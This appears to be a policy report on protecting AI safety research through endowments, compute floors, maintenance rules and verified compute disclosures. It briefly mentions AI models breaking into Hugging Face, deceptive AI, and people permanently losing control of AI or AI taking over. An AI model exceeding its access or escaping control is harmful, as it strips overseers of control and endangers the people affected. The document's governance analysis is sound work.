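Research on companies owned by Danish industrial foundations is mostly favorable. The economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that these companies borrow less than others, replace their managers less often and survive longer. Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann also found that the companies tend to perform better when there is more "managerial distance" between the foundation and the business, for example when different people sit on the two boards. On that evidence, OpenAI's overlapping boards are a weakness even commercially.

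These studies can't show that foundation ownership caused the differences, since founders may be more likely to leave a sound company to a foundation than a struggling one. They also measure company performance, not whether a foundation will pay for research that could stop a product. Novo Nordisk's foundation seldom faces that question because drug regulators decide whether a medicine is safe enough to sell, whereas AI developers still make most such decisions themselves.

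### The AI Safety Fund and its change of administrator

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is much smaller than these foundations, but it funds only AI safety and security research. If its roughly $10 million were invested as an endowment, it would pay out about $500,000 a year, enough for perhaps one or two senior researchers. The fund spends its principal instead, and has made two rounds of grants.

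The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the money directly since then. A body whose founding members develop frontier models therefore now administers grants for independent tests of frontier models, although it may do so well.

The fund's founders could have reduced this risk by naming a backup administrator with no ties to the developers. A safety endowment meant to last for decades would need such a clause even more, because some of the organizations it relied on would almost certainly close or change their purpose.

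The Forum plans to use what remains for narrow projects on urgent obstacles to safety research. That suits a small fund with no regular income, since a finished experiment is more useful than half of a ten-year program. But researchers who need steady support for long projects will have to find another funder.

### An institute that its funders couldn't control

The institute that Wallsten proposed in March 2026 comes closest to having all four features, although it would study AI governance rather than model safety. Its $250 million endowment would equal what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a little over two days, or about 0.15 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. The price is therefore not much of an obstacle, but developers would have to be willing to pay for research they couldn't control.

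Wallsten points to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, as evidence that a technology company will sometimes do this. Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022. Meta couldn't take back the first payment, but the board needed a second one within three years, and Meta could have refused. An irrevocable trust protects only the money already in it, so if the trust spends its principal, its founder keeps influence over what happens next.

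Wallsten therefore considers it dangerous to rely on one funder, even a well-meaning one, and recommends several funding sources, each with legal protections. Having several developers as donors would only partly help, because a downturn in AI could hit all of them at once. The trustees could avoid much of this risk by taking cash and investing it outside the industry.

An endowment would remove the pressure to please funders, but Wallsten warns that an institute can also fail for internal reasons. Institutions tend to drift toward questions that are easy to measure, and clever researchers without a clear common problem may do good work on questions that don't matter. He cites a study of six interdisciplinary university research centers, most of which worked as loose collections of individuals despite having enough money.

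Wallsten wants the institute to have a way of winding up because a permanent endowment, unlike a short-term grant, gives no one a regular opportunity to stop funding work that has lost its value. The founders would have to choose carefully who could close the institute. If the donors could, they would regain much of the influence that the irrevocable trust was supposed to remove, and if only its own trustees could, they might keep it open long after it had stopped being useful. One option would be to have an outside panel review the institute every ten years, with the power to recommend closure, and to require the remaining money to go to another independent research group so that no donor could gain from it.

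## Would a required share of compute protect safety work better than a fund?

A developer could also protect safety research by reserving a minimum percentage of its compute for it. Unlike a fund, this needs no principal, and the amount reserved grows with the developer's total compute. The minimum could be a company's own policy, an agreement among several companies or a legal requirement.

### How a floor compares with a fund

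The floor's biggest advantage is that it grows with the developer's research compute. In the earlier example of research spending that doubles every year, a 6 percent floor would still provide 6 percent of research compute after three years, while the fund would provide 0.8 percent. The developer also wouldn't have to part with tens of billions of dollars at the start. Instead, it would commit some of its chips to safety work every day for as long as the floor lasted.

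A floor would also provide capacity on the systems that run unreleased models, which a fund can't buy without the developer's consent. But it wouldn't pay salaries, so managers could meet the floor and still dismiss half the safety researchers, perhaps using the chips for automated research that nobody had time to check.

An irrevocable fund is much harder to reverse than a required share of compute set by company policy, which directors can repeal at their next meeting. A charter clause or a law would make the requirement firmer, but legislatures can repeal laws and regulators can grant exceptions, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Vermont Yankee. Repeal would immediately end the safety team's claim on future compute, while an independent fund would still hold whatever it had received.

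A floor set as a share of compute shrinks in proportion when the developer's compute shrinks. A fall in revenue might not reduce compute for a while, because many compute contracts last several years, but it would immediately lower a floor set as a percentage of revenue. If the company closed, a floor would provide nothing, while a fund could still pay the researchers to work elsewhere. A floor is therefore most useful while a developer is growing, and a fund when it is in trouble.

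### Smoothing a floor

A developer could smooth a floor as trustees smooth an endowment's payouts, but the usual formulas work badly for a company that is growing fast. Suppose safety research gets 10 percent of a developer's research compute, which doubles twice and then falls by 30 percent. The table compares three rules, in units of compute:

| Year | Research compute | Plain 10% floor | 80/20 mix | Floor with limited cuts |
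|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 400 | 40 | 17.6 | 40 |
| 4 | 280 | 28 | 19.7 | 36 |
| 5 | 280 | 28 | 21.3 | 32.4 |

The 80/20 mix puts 80 percent of the weight on last year's safety compute, much as Yale does with its payout. It avoids a cut in the fourth year only because it gave safety research so little compute in the earlier years. By the third year the safety team has 4.4 percent of research compute instead of 10 percent, and over the five years it gets 81 units instead of 126.

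The rule in the last column smooths only decreases. Each year the safety team gets 10 percent of current research compute or 90 percent of its own compute from the year before, whichever is larger. It benefits from growth at once, and its compute never falls by more than 10 percent in a year. This protection slightly reduces the compute left for other researchers, which falls by 32 percent in the fourth year, compared with 30 percent under the plain floor.

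The accounting period matters too. If the floor applied only to the yearly average, managers could give safety research nothing for three quarters and 40 percent in the last one. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge allowed a similar delay, if read as letting most of the compute come late. If the floor applied every week, a large training run might violate it. A workable compromise might be 10 percent over the year and at least 7 percent in every quarter.

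### How large a share?

The best-known proposal, cited by Gan, is the 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They based the figure on wanting spending on safety to be comparable to spending on capabilities, not on an estimate of what the research would cost. A third is about five and a half times the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic reported. But "ethical use" could include much work that has little to do with controlling future models. A budget also includes salaries, so a developer could get part of the way to a third by hiring people without giving them many chips.

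*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes much tighter limits on how AI companies use their compute. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent to serve customers and at least 25 percent for "transparent" safety research, leaving no more than 5 percent for everything else, including capability research. The main purpose is to slow the development of dangerous capabilities, and the safety minimum helps by taking up compute that could otherwise go to capability research.

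Transparency is meant to spare auditors from judging what counts as safety research. A company would have to publish the code and results from the compute reserved for safety, with limited exceptions, so it would gain little by secretly using that compute to get ahead. But some safety research may be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, and generous exceptions for it would weaken the rule.

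Lifland and colleagues offer 70 and 25 percent as examples, in a set of proposals they worked out in about a week. They want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the minimums as it learns how well they work. They also suggest two other kinds of limit. One would make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after training a model before using it for AI research. The other would cap existential risk, for example at less than 1 percent per month. Even this cap would permit a lot of danger, since a company that ran a 1 percent risk every month would have about an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year.

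In November 2026 Dean and Larsen, who also contributed to the August proposals, suggested a cap of 15 percent on the compute used for capability research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

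A company could comply with a cap on capability research without giving its safety team any more compute. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, but research that doesn't improve capabilities rises only from 4 to 11 percent. Customers get 32 of the 45 percentage points freed.

The third number comes from a LessWrong post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026). ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Under the proposal, a developer would give 25 percent of its compute to safety by the time models reached 205 points, and more as they improved further.

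The 25 percent is an analogy with nuclear power. ptd puts the lower bound for safety at 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital cost, and takes the midpoint. The 205 points come from comparing disasters:

- The Chernobyl accident caused about $700 billion in damage.
- The most damaging AI attack so far, by ptd's reckoning, was a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169.
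- Five more points have tended to go with a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can complete, so ptd assumes that five points also double the danger.

Damage on Chernobyl's scale is 117 to 233 times the damage from the hack, or roughly seven to eight doublings. That corresponds to 34 to 39 points, which gives a threshold of 203 to 208.

ptd admits that the assumption about danger is heavily simplified. The nuclear percentage is a weak guide as well, since it mostly covers equipment that keeps a well-understood design safe, which is closer to OpenAI's running costs for monitoring than to research. And 205 points is late. A forecasting model that ptd cites puts AI that outperforms top experts at 210 points, only one doubling later. The post defends the number as something companies might actually accept, and as a precedent for stricter rules. Its most useful idea for a developer is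 probably the trigger, because managers can agree to a demanding floor more easily before it costs them anything.

The proposals calculate safety's share from different totals. Suppose a developer uses 70 percent of its compute for research, as the earlier estimate for Anthropic assumed, and currently gives 6 percent of that research compute to safety. Safety then gets about 4 percent of all the developer's compute.

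| Proposal | Rule | Compute guaranteed to safety, as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and co-authors | At least a third of the research and development budget | About 23%, if compute follows the budget |
| Lifland and colleagues | At least 25% of compute, plus 70% for customers | 25% |
| ptd | 25% of compute by 205 points | 25%, but not yet |
| Dean and Larsen | At most 15% of compute for capability research | None |

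### What a larger share might achieve

None of these proposals estimates how much the extra compute would improve safety. Gan tries to do so with a model of a single developer during 18 months of rapid progress, ending with AI that outperforms top experts. At the start, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share gives safety research eight times as much compute by the end.

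The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan uses a 75 percent probability of this if the developer keeps its original split, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. Three quarters of the danger arises in the second half of capability development, when the models are strongest. Part of the danger builds up each month a dangerous model is in use, and part comes from each step to a stronger model, however quickly the developer takes it.

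Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later danger by e⁻ˢ. If safety research gets a share *s* of all compute, each month adds

0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s* ÷ 5%))

to *S*. The first half of the bracket is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company finds out by watching its models in use. The second half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

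The regulator in the model lets customers lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received, or about two months' worth. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, their share of compute can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent while the share for safety rises to 14.8 percent. Customers lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value, because Gan assumes they give up their least valuable uses first. Learning speeds up by about 36 percent, and by the end of the period the danger is 43 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75 to 58 percent.

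Spending more of the safety compute early reduces it further at the same cost to customers:

| How the developer divides its compute | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Original split | 5% | 75% |
| Constant higher share | 14.8% | 58% |
| One change of share | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway through | 51% |

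Early work helps because knowledge protects against all later danger, and most of the danger comes late. Customers also lose less, since models are weaker at the start and there is less compute to give up. The fall from 75 to 51 percent comes from the last row, so a company with a constant floor shouldn't expect a fall that large even if every assumption in the model were right. The constant floor achieves about 70 percent of the improvement, and it would be much simpler to write into a contract or law.

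In Gan's model, the best safety share starts high and falls, while ptd wants it to rise with capabilities. Gan's conclusion could reverse if safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months modeled as AI systems improved. That is possible, since researchers may learn far more about deception from an AI system that is good at it. Gan's model also treats the danger as over once the 18 months end, which may understate the value of late research.

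Capability research should supply some of the extra compute unless customers could use more than about 64 percent of all compute once the period of rapid progress ends, in which case taking it all from customers sacrifices less. If customers could never use more than their original 45 percent, the best constant split gives 40.7 percent to capability research and 14.3 percent to safety. This split lowers the probability of catastrophe to 55 percent and delays the final capabilities by just over a month.

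Capability research also becomes the better source of extra compute for safety work when it starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, because each chip it gives up then slows it less. Anthropic may be above that threshold. Its accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that figure includes free users and some safety work. Based on those numbers, Gan would take the extra safety compute from capability research.

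A regulator would have to choose a floor before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tests how much this matters with 13 versions of the model, which vary how productive the research is, whether its results still apply to stronger models and whether the danger continues afterwards. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also improve capabilities, the chosen constant split comes within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant split for that version. A regulator would therefore lose little by committing early to that split instead of another constant one, but a well-timed schedule would do nearly 7 points better in the baseline.

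In the three versions where safety work also improves capabilities, committing early can lose almost 6 points with the same budget. This overlap reduces the delay and the cost to customers, so a regulator who knew about it could have required a higher safety share. In the model, auditors can see how a company uses its compute, but in practice this depends on definitions that companies may try to exploit.

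All these probabilities depend on assumptions. Gan sets the productivity of safety research, for example, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the research were only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stayed the same, the probability of catastrophe would be 97.9 percent under the original split and 96.8 percent with a constant safety share of 14.5 percent. The results are better evidence about when to spend safety compute than about how much safety a particular floor would provide.

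### Does any law or agreement require a safety share?

As of early December 2026, no US law appears to require a developer to give safety research a fixed share of its compute or budget. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them decide how much to spend. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers first include figures on compute use in these frameworks and later move the figures to financial reports, where false figures would bring more serious liability.

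The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, doesn't set a share either. The companies promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models and have internal teams make sure the controls work. Independent auditors will assess the controls, and a committee of each company's board will oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research and doesn't specify who would have to give it up.

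Checking controls is different from doing research. A company could meet this part of the accord with a competent team that tests its existing safeguards, while shrinking its research on controlling future models. It might staff the new team with safety researchers, who are among the few people qualified.

The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". It is unclear whether it will stay that way. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Even a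 binding version would need an additional clause to protect a safety budget.

### Binding one developer or all of them

If every developer must give the same share of its compute to safety, their relative positions stay about the same. Suppose one developer has 200 units of compute and its rival has 100. If both give 10 percent to safety, they have 180 and 90 left for other work, and the leader still has twice as much. If only the leader gives 10 percent, it has 180 left to the rival's 100, and its lead shrinks. A company that set up its own safety fund would lose ground in the same way.

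The race model from *Racing to the Precipice* shows how large the difference can be. In the earlier example, a leader with a lead of 0.1 could maintain a safety level of only 0.2 without tempting its rival to overtake. If a law requires everyone to maintain at least 0.6, the rival can't go below that, so the leader can choose any level up to almost 0.7 and still win. If it chooses the highest of these, the risk of disaster falls from 80 percent to just over 30. The law forces the leader up to the minimum and also lets it use its whole lead for extra caution.

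A common rule would also help developers keep customers. If one developer moved a fifth of the compute that serves its customers to safety research, some customers would go to a competitor with spare capacity. Customers would have fewer alternatives if every developer did the same, and higher prices might make up part of the lost revenue. However, competitors who agreed among themselves to cut service to customers could face an antitrust challenge, so a legal requirement would be safer for them than a private agreement.

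A required share of compute for safety work only removes competitive pressure if each company believes the others are complying. Dean and Larsen therefore want independent auditors to verify how companies use their compute, so that competitors can trust a company that says it is slowing down. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs this kind of check, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored compute. A fund covers only one company, so it doesn't depend on rivals' honesty, but it also gives the company no assurance about what they are doing.

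An American law wouldn't bind developers in China. Whether that matters depends on how much a rule slows American companies, and Gan's assumptions allow a rough comparison. If capability research gets a constant share *x* of compute, it reaches the final capabilities in month

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ √(*x* ÷ 50%)).

If capability research keeps its original 50 percent, the final capabilities arrive in month 18. A 15 percent cap would postpone them to about month 25, a delay of seven months, which is somewhat shorter than Dean and Larsen's rough estimate of a year. If capability research got only the 5 percent that Lifland and colleagues' example minimums could leave it, the final capabilities would arrive in about month 33, a delay of 15 months. Gan allows a delay of at most 12 months, assuming that a rival needs about a year to catch up.

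A floor of around 15 percent for safety would fit easily within that limit. It would cause no delay if the compute were taken from customers, and a delay of only about a month if capability research contributed as in Gan's example. Stricter limits might also slow Chinese developers somewhat. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal, but they still want an international agreement to replace domestic rules as soon as possible.

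## Would protected money add to safety work or replace it?

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research, and an independent fund starts paying the same team another $50 million. The developer then moves $30 million of its own money to capability research. The team now has $120 million, so the fund's $50 million has added only $20 million to its budget. Nobody has broken the fund's terms, because all $50 million went to safety researchers.

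When protected money replaces money a company would have spent anyway, economists call it substitution, or crowding out. A growing company can do this without cutting its safety budget. For example, executives who had planned to double the budget from $100 million to $200 million could raise it to only $170 million because the fund will add $50 million. The safety team would have $220 million, more than twice as much as before, and only the executives would know that the company had planned to contribute $30 million more.

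A developer can't cut more of its own safety funding than it was going to spend. If the fund paid $150 million a year to a team that would otherwise have received $100 million from the company, the team would still gain $50 million a year even if the company stopped its own funding. A fund that pays less than the company would have spent on safety might add nothing.

### Lottery money for schools

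American states have run into the same problem with lotteries. Many earmark lottery profits for education, but they also spend a great deal of other money on schools. Novarro (2002), in *Does Earmarking Matter?*, points out that legislators can therefore use the lottery money for schools and move an equal amount of ordinary revenue elsewhere. In standard economic theory, the earmark should make no difference to how much states spend on schools.

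Earmarking money for a purpose does seem to raise spending on it by some amount. Novarro found that a dollar of lottery profits earmarked for education raised education spending by about 36 cents more than a dollar with no earmark. Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, followed the 38 states with lotteries over several years. Sixteen of them earmarked the profits for primary and secondary schools, and in those states 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached local school districts. Where the profits went into the state's general fund, each dollar still raised state funding for schools by about 30 cents, so the earmark itself added roughly 20 to 40 cents.

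Some money was also lost at the district level. Evans and Zhang found that districts spent at least 80 percent of the lottery money they received on schools. Across both stages, at least 40 to 56 cents of the original dollar paid for schooling. A safety fund could also lose money in two stages, first if the developer cut the safety team's budget and again if the team's managers lent researchers to a product launch.

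*Supplement or Supplant?* (2020) used data from all 50 states from 1990 to 2009 to test whether lottery revenue earmarked for higher education added to state funding or replaced it. Its difference-in-differences design compared the change in funding in states that introduced an earmark with the change over the same years in states that didn't. State funding for higher education rose by about 5 percent, starting in the second year after the earmark, according to Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue*. It rose even after the researchers subtracted the lottery money and other non-tax revenue, so the states were not simply replacing taxes with lottery profits. But they also cut financial aid for poorer students by about 12 percent, while aid based on academic merit grew.

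Similarly, a developer's total safety budget might rise because the fund paid for popular work, such as protecting customers from hackers, while the company cut its research on controlling future models.

Jones, in *Education's gambling problem*, reached a less encouraging result. Using donor surveys and nonprofits' tax returns, Jones found that private donations to education groups fell when a state introduced a lottery to support education. The groups don't seem to have tried any less hard to raise money, so donors were apparently responding to publicity about the new funding. Jones also found no evidence that states significantly increased their education spending, though a modest increase could be hard to detect because lottery profits are small compared with education budgets. The fall in donations should worry anyone planning a safety fund. If a developer announced a $40 billion endowment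 for its own safety research, donors might well decide that independent safety groups no longer needed their money.

### Why some of the money sticks

Economists call the tendency of money to stay where it is first allocated the flypaper effect. One likely reason is habit. People who set budgets usually start from last year's figures and adjust them a little, so new money can take years to displace old money. An earmark also gives its beneficiaries grounds to object if their other funding is cut. If voters approved a lottery because it would help schools, a legislator who cuts the schools' ordinary funding will have to explain the cut to them.

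These reasons probably apply less strongly to an AI developer. OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, so a team there can rely on habit for months rather than years. The safety team's managers would notice a cut, but they work for the people who made it and may not be free to complain in public. Unlike a state that spends generously on schools, an AI developer also has close rivals that could overtake it within a few months.

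If 50 to 70 percent of the fund's $50 million added to safety spending instead of replacing money the developer would have spent anyway, the safety budget would grow by $25 million to $35 million. That range comes from school finance, and the share could easily be lower for a developer in a close race.

### Making the developer keep up its own spending

A fund can reduce substitution by requiring the developer to maintain its own safety spending. Title I, the federal aid program for schools with many poor students, has rules of this kind. A district must generally keep its combined state and local spending at or above 90 percent of the previous year's level, or it can lose some of the federal money. It must also show that Title I schools get the same state and local funding they would have received without the federal money. Brookings notes that lottery earmarks for higher education have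 few such safeguards, if any.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal at a fast-growing company. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety now and doubles its total research spending every year. The table shows how much of its own money it would have to spend on safety after three years.

| The developer must spend at least | Minimum after three years |
|---|---|
| 90% of what it spent the year before | $73 million |
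| Its starting budget plus 3% inflation a year | $109 million |
| The same share of research spending as at the start | $800 million |

Under either of the first two rules, the developer could let its safety research shrink to a tiny fraction of its total research and still comply. The last rule would prevent that, but it amounts to a required share of research spending, so a developer that accepted it would already have made the larger promise. The fund's payout would add to that required spending and would continue even if the developer later broke the promise.

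A developer that knew a fund was coming could also cut its safety budget the year before to lower the baseline. Basing the baseline on an average of several earlier years would make this harder. The rule should cover compute as well as money, because managers could keep paying the safety team's salaries but give its chips to another team.

The threat of losing federal money is effective with a school district because the district wants the money. But if a safety fund stopped paying a developer that had cut its safety budget, the developer's safety researchers would lose money twice. It would be better to make the developer pay the shortfall to an outside safety group, or to let the trustees move the fund's grants to such a group.

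The fund could instead match the developer's spending. If it paid $1 for every $2 the developer spent, the team would start with the same $150 million. A $30 million cut by the developer would then reduce the fund's payment by $15 million, leaving the team with $105 million instead of the $120 million it would have if the fund's payment were fixed. Managers would have a stronger reason not to cut, but if they cut anyway, the fund would pay less when the team needed it most. Matching therefore gives up much of the protection an endowment is supposed to provide.

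### Calling more work safety research

A developer can also keep its safety budget up on paper by counting other spending as safety work. Chinese companies relabeled other costs as research in a similar way under a tax program called InnoCom. Before 2008, a company that spent more than 5 percent of its sales on research and development paid tax on its profits at 15 percent instead of 33 percent, according to VoxEU. A company with sales of $100 million, profits of $10 million and research spending of $4.5 million could therefore save $1.8 million in tax by relabeling slightly more than $500,000 of its other costs as research.

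*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used companies' tax returns and changes in the program's rules, and found that reported research rose significantly and that some of the increase was real. Using a model of how companies choose between doing research and relabeling other costs as research, Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabeled. If an AI developer relabeled to the same extent, a requirement to spend 10 percent on safety would put about 7.6 percent into actual safety work.

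Chen and colleagues also found that when relabeling is common, thresholds like InnoCom's work better than tax credits. A plausible reason is that a credit rewards every relabeled dollar, while a company that has reached a threshold gains nothing by relabeling more. By the same logic, matching grants would be especially easy to exploit, because every dollar of product spending that managers relabeled as safety research would bring in another 50 cents.

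Managers at an AI developer may be able to label product work as safety research without lying, because safety research and capability research overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and their preferences guide its further training. Safety researchers helped develop the method to teach AI systems what people want, and developers then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. A manager could honestly call such a project safety research when defending the safety budget and product development when explaining it to investors.

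### Where to draw the line

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of the work that a limit on capability research should cover. They want a limit based on this definition to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or rename their projects to escape it. They also want the definition to be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagreed about its usefulness.

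Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would achieve all of this. Westover and Sheffield think a narrower definition may be worth the extra complexity, because it would let companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety. It would also let them keep serving outside users, which spreads the power of the models and knowledge of what they can do.

In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much work as capability research than too little. Wrongly counting a harmless project leaves the company with slightly less compute for other capability research, but if a project that speeds up AI is wrongly exempted, other teams can use the same loophole until the limit no longer restricts capability research. Small projects matter much less because they don't use enough compute to affect the total.

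Dean and Larsen take a similar approach in their plan to limit capability research, and two examples show where it becomes awkward:

- Suppose a safety team removes instructions for making biological weapons from a model's training data. Dean and Larsen list data filtering among the central examples of capability work, since better data usually makes a better model. The team only wants to make the model less dangerous, but capability researchers could use much of the same software to remove low-quality text.
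- Suppose another team tests whether a new model can break into computer systems. Dean and Larsen would divide a company's internal use of its models, including such tests, according to whether the work significantly helps capabilities. A test that only informs the decision to release a model would probably count as safety work. If engineers also used the scores to choose between training methods, it would be hard to call the same test anything but capability research.

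Over-counting makes sense if the goal is to slow AI down, but it could distort a protected safety budget. Researchers would have an incentive to avoid projects that might improve capabilities, even if those projects were the best way to make a model safer. If the line proves too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest ending the exemption for "narrow safety activities". Safety researchers would then have to compete with capability researchers for compute under the same limit.

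A safety budget needs a second boundary, between safety research and other work that doesn't improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield's proposal allows "narrow product development" outside the limit. If a rule required only a minimum amount of research that doesn't improve capabilities, a developer might meet it by designing a better phone app.

### How a compute disclosure would work

To check whether protected money adds to safety work or replaces it, outsiders need to know how a developer uses its chips. Dean, Larsen and Lifland propose regular reports called verified compute allocation disclosures.

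The company would first log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record how many chip-hours the job used, on what kind of chip and when. For research, the log would also identify the job's owner, code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. Those links would help an auditor follow a project that began as a safety experiment and later launched a large training run. For customers, the company would log which model they used and how much text they processed. It would also keep the conversation unless it had agreed not to retain that customer's data.

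Next, the company would add up the hours and classify the work. It would have to convert the hours to a common unit, because newer chips do more computing per hour. Suppose a safety team used 1,000 hours on H100s while everyone else used 9,000 hours on GB200s, which do about 2.5 times as much computing per hour. The safety team would have used 10 percent of the chip-hours but only about 4 percent of the computing. Without the conversion, a developer that gave its safety team the oldest chips could make its safety share look more than twice as large as it was.

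AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capability research and other uses, and estimate how many chips were idle. Some jobs belong partly in two categories. In Dean and Larsen's example, 19 percent of compute serves customers, but the company later trains its models on some of the results. The compute that produced those results, 2 percent of the company's total, counts toward capabilities.

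Lifland explains that an independent auditor would need to check both that the work it can see matches the company's figures and that there is no substantial computing it can't see. If the company showed the auditor 100 units of compute, with 6 used for safety, the reported share would be 6 percent. But if the company had another 50 units elsewhere, all used for capability research, the true share would be 4 percent.

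Measurements from outside the chips could help with the first check. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies whether the electric current a chip draws fits the work a company has declared, such as training a model or running one. The current would not show whether a training run was for safety or capabilities. Anthropic also wants its planned outside evaluators to monitor how it allocates compute, and they would be much better placed to ask what a project was for.

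Finally, the company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen want each report to give the overall division of compute, explain how the company and auditor reached the figures, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the remaining error. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research. The company would pick these at random, with larger projects more likely to appear.

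The random sample would be quite effective against large-scale relabeling. If a tenth of the compute in this category really went to capability research, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects came from that tenth would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96 percent.

If only 1 percent did, the chance would be 26 percent in one report but more than 99 percent over a year of reports every two weeks. Someone would still have to recognize the project as capability research from a description written by the company.

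### How accurate could it be?

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would face heavy pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. They published the plan quickly and say they aren't very confident in any detail, so the figure is best treated as a rough target.

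If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, it is accurate enough for some rules but not others. Under Dean and Larsen's 15 percent cap, capability research might actually get 21 percent, still far below the 64 percent in their example of a company with no limit. But the same error could hide the whole safety budget of a company like Anthropic, whose safety research may get only about 4 percent of its total compute. A minimum of 25 percent would be much easier to check, since a company that appeared to meet it would be giving safety at least 19 percent.

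A company could evade the limit by doing some of its research on computers outside the system or by misclassifying work inside it. Executives could lie, and employees could mislead the executives. A company could also follow the written rules while defeating their purpose, without anyone lying. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they aren't using outside computers or misclassifying work to escape the limit. They expect this to make companies check themselves more carefully, since a chief executive and board would want to be very sure the published statements were true.

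Auditors also need funding that doesn't make them dependent on the company they audit. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models used $400,000 worth of AI model access, which OpenAI paid for. OpenAI may not have influenced the findings, but an auditor that needs a company's credits to finish its work depends on that company's continued goodwill. Stan also reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Certification could help establish who is competent and independent, but someone would still have to pay for the audits. A safety endowment could reasonably cover these costs, which are tiny compared with a developer's compute bill and awkward for the developer to pay directly.

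### Tracing money is easier than judging research

Auditing an endowment is simpler in most respects. The money is already in a common unit, and an outside custodian can hold it until the trustees approve a payment. The auditor can match each payment to a bank transfer and a researcher's salary. Colleges that spent restricted money by accident found out at the next audit.

But an auditor who traced every dollar of the fund's $50 million to the safety team could easily miss the $30 million the developer had taken away. A compute disclosure covers the whole company, so it would show whether safety's share of the company's own compute fell after the fund opened. It wouldn't prove that the fund caused the fall, and it wouldn't cover salaries. A maintenance rule could use the disclosures for its compute requirement and the company's audited accounts for its spending requirement.

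Neither kind of audit measures how much safer the models become. Chen and colleagues estimated that doubling research spending would raise Chinese companies' productivity by 9 percent. Safety research has no measure as convenient as productivity, and its return on extra spending could be higher or lower. If experienced researchers are scarce, some of the money will go to outbidding other safety groups for the same people, and a protected budget could double with hardly any increase in the number of good experiments.

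The number of papers published or tests run would be a poor measure of the research, because both are easy to increase without learning much. Better signs would be that an outside group had reproduced an important result, or that a method had caught a dangerous flaw that existing tests missed. Even these would undervalue some good research. A team that spends two years showing that a promising way of controlling AI doesn't work may produce no new method, but it could stop a developer from relying on one that would fail.

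Protection can also keep weak research going, as it could have done at OpenAI if the Superalignment team's ideas really were poor. The fund could reduce this risk by protecting the total amount and making projects compete for it. Reviewers with no responsibility for the company's products could stop funding a project that wasn't making progress and give its money to another safety team, so that a failed project wouldn't give executives an excuse to take the money back.
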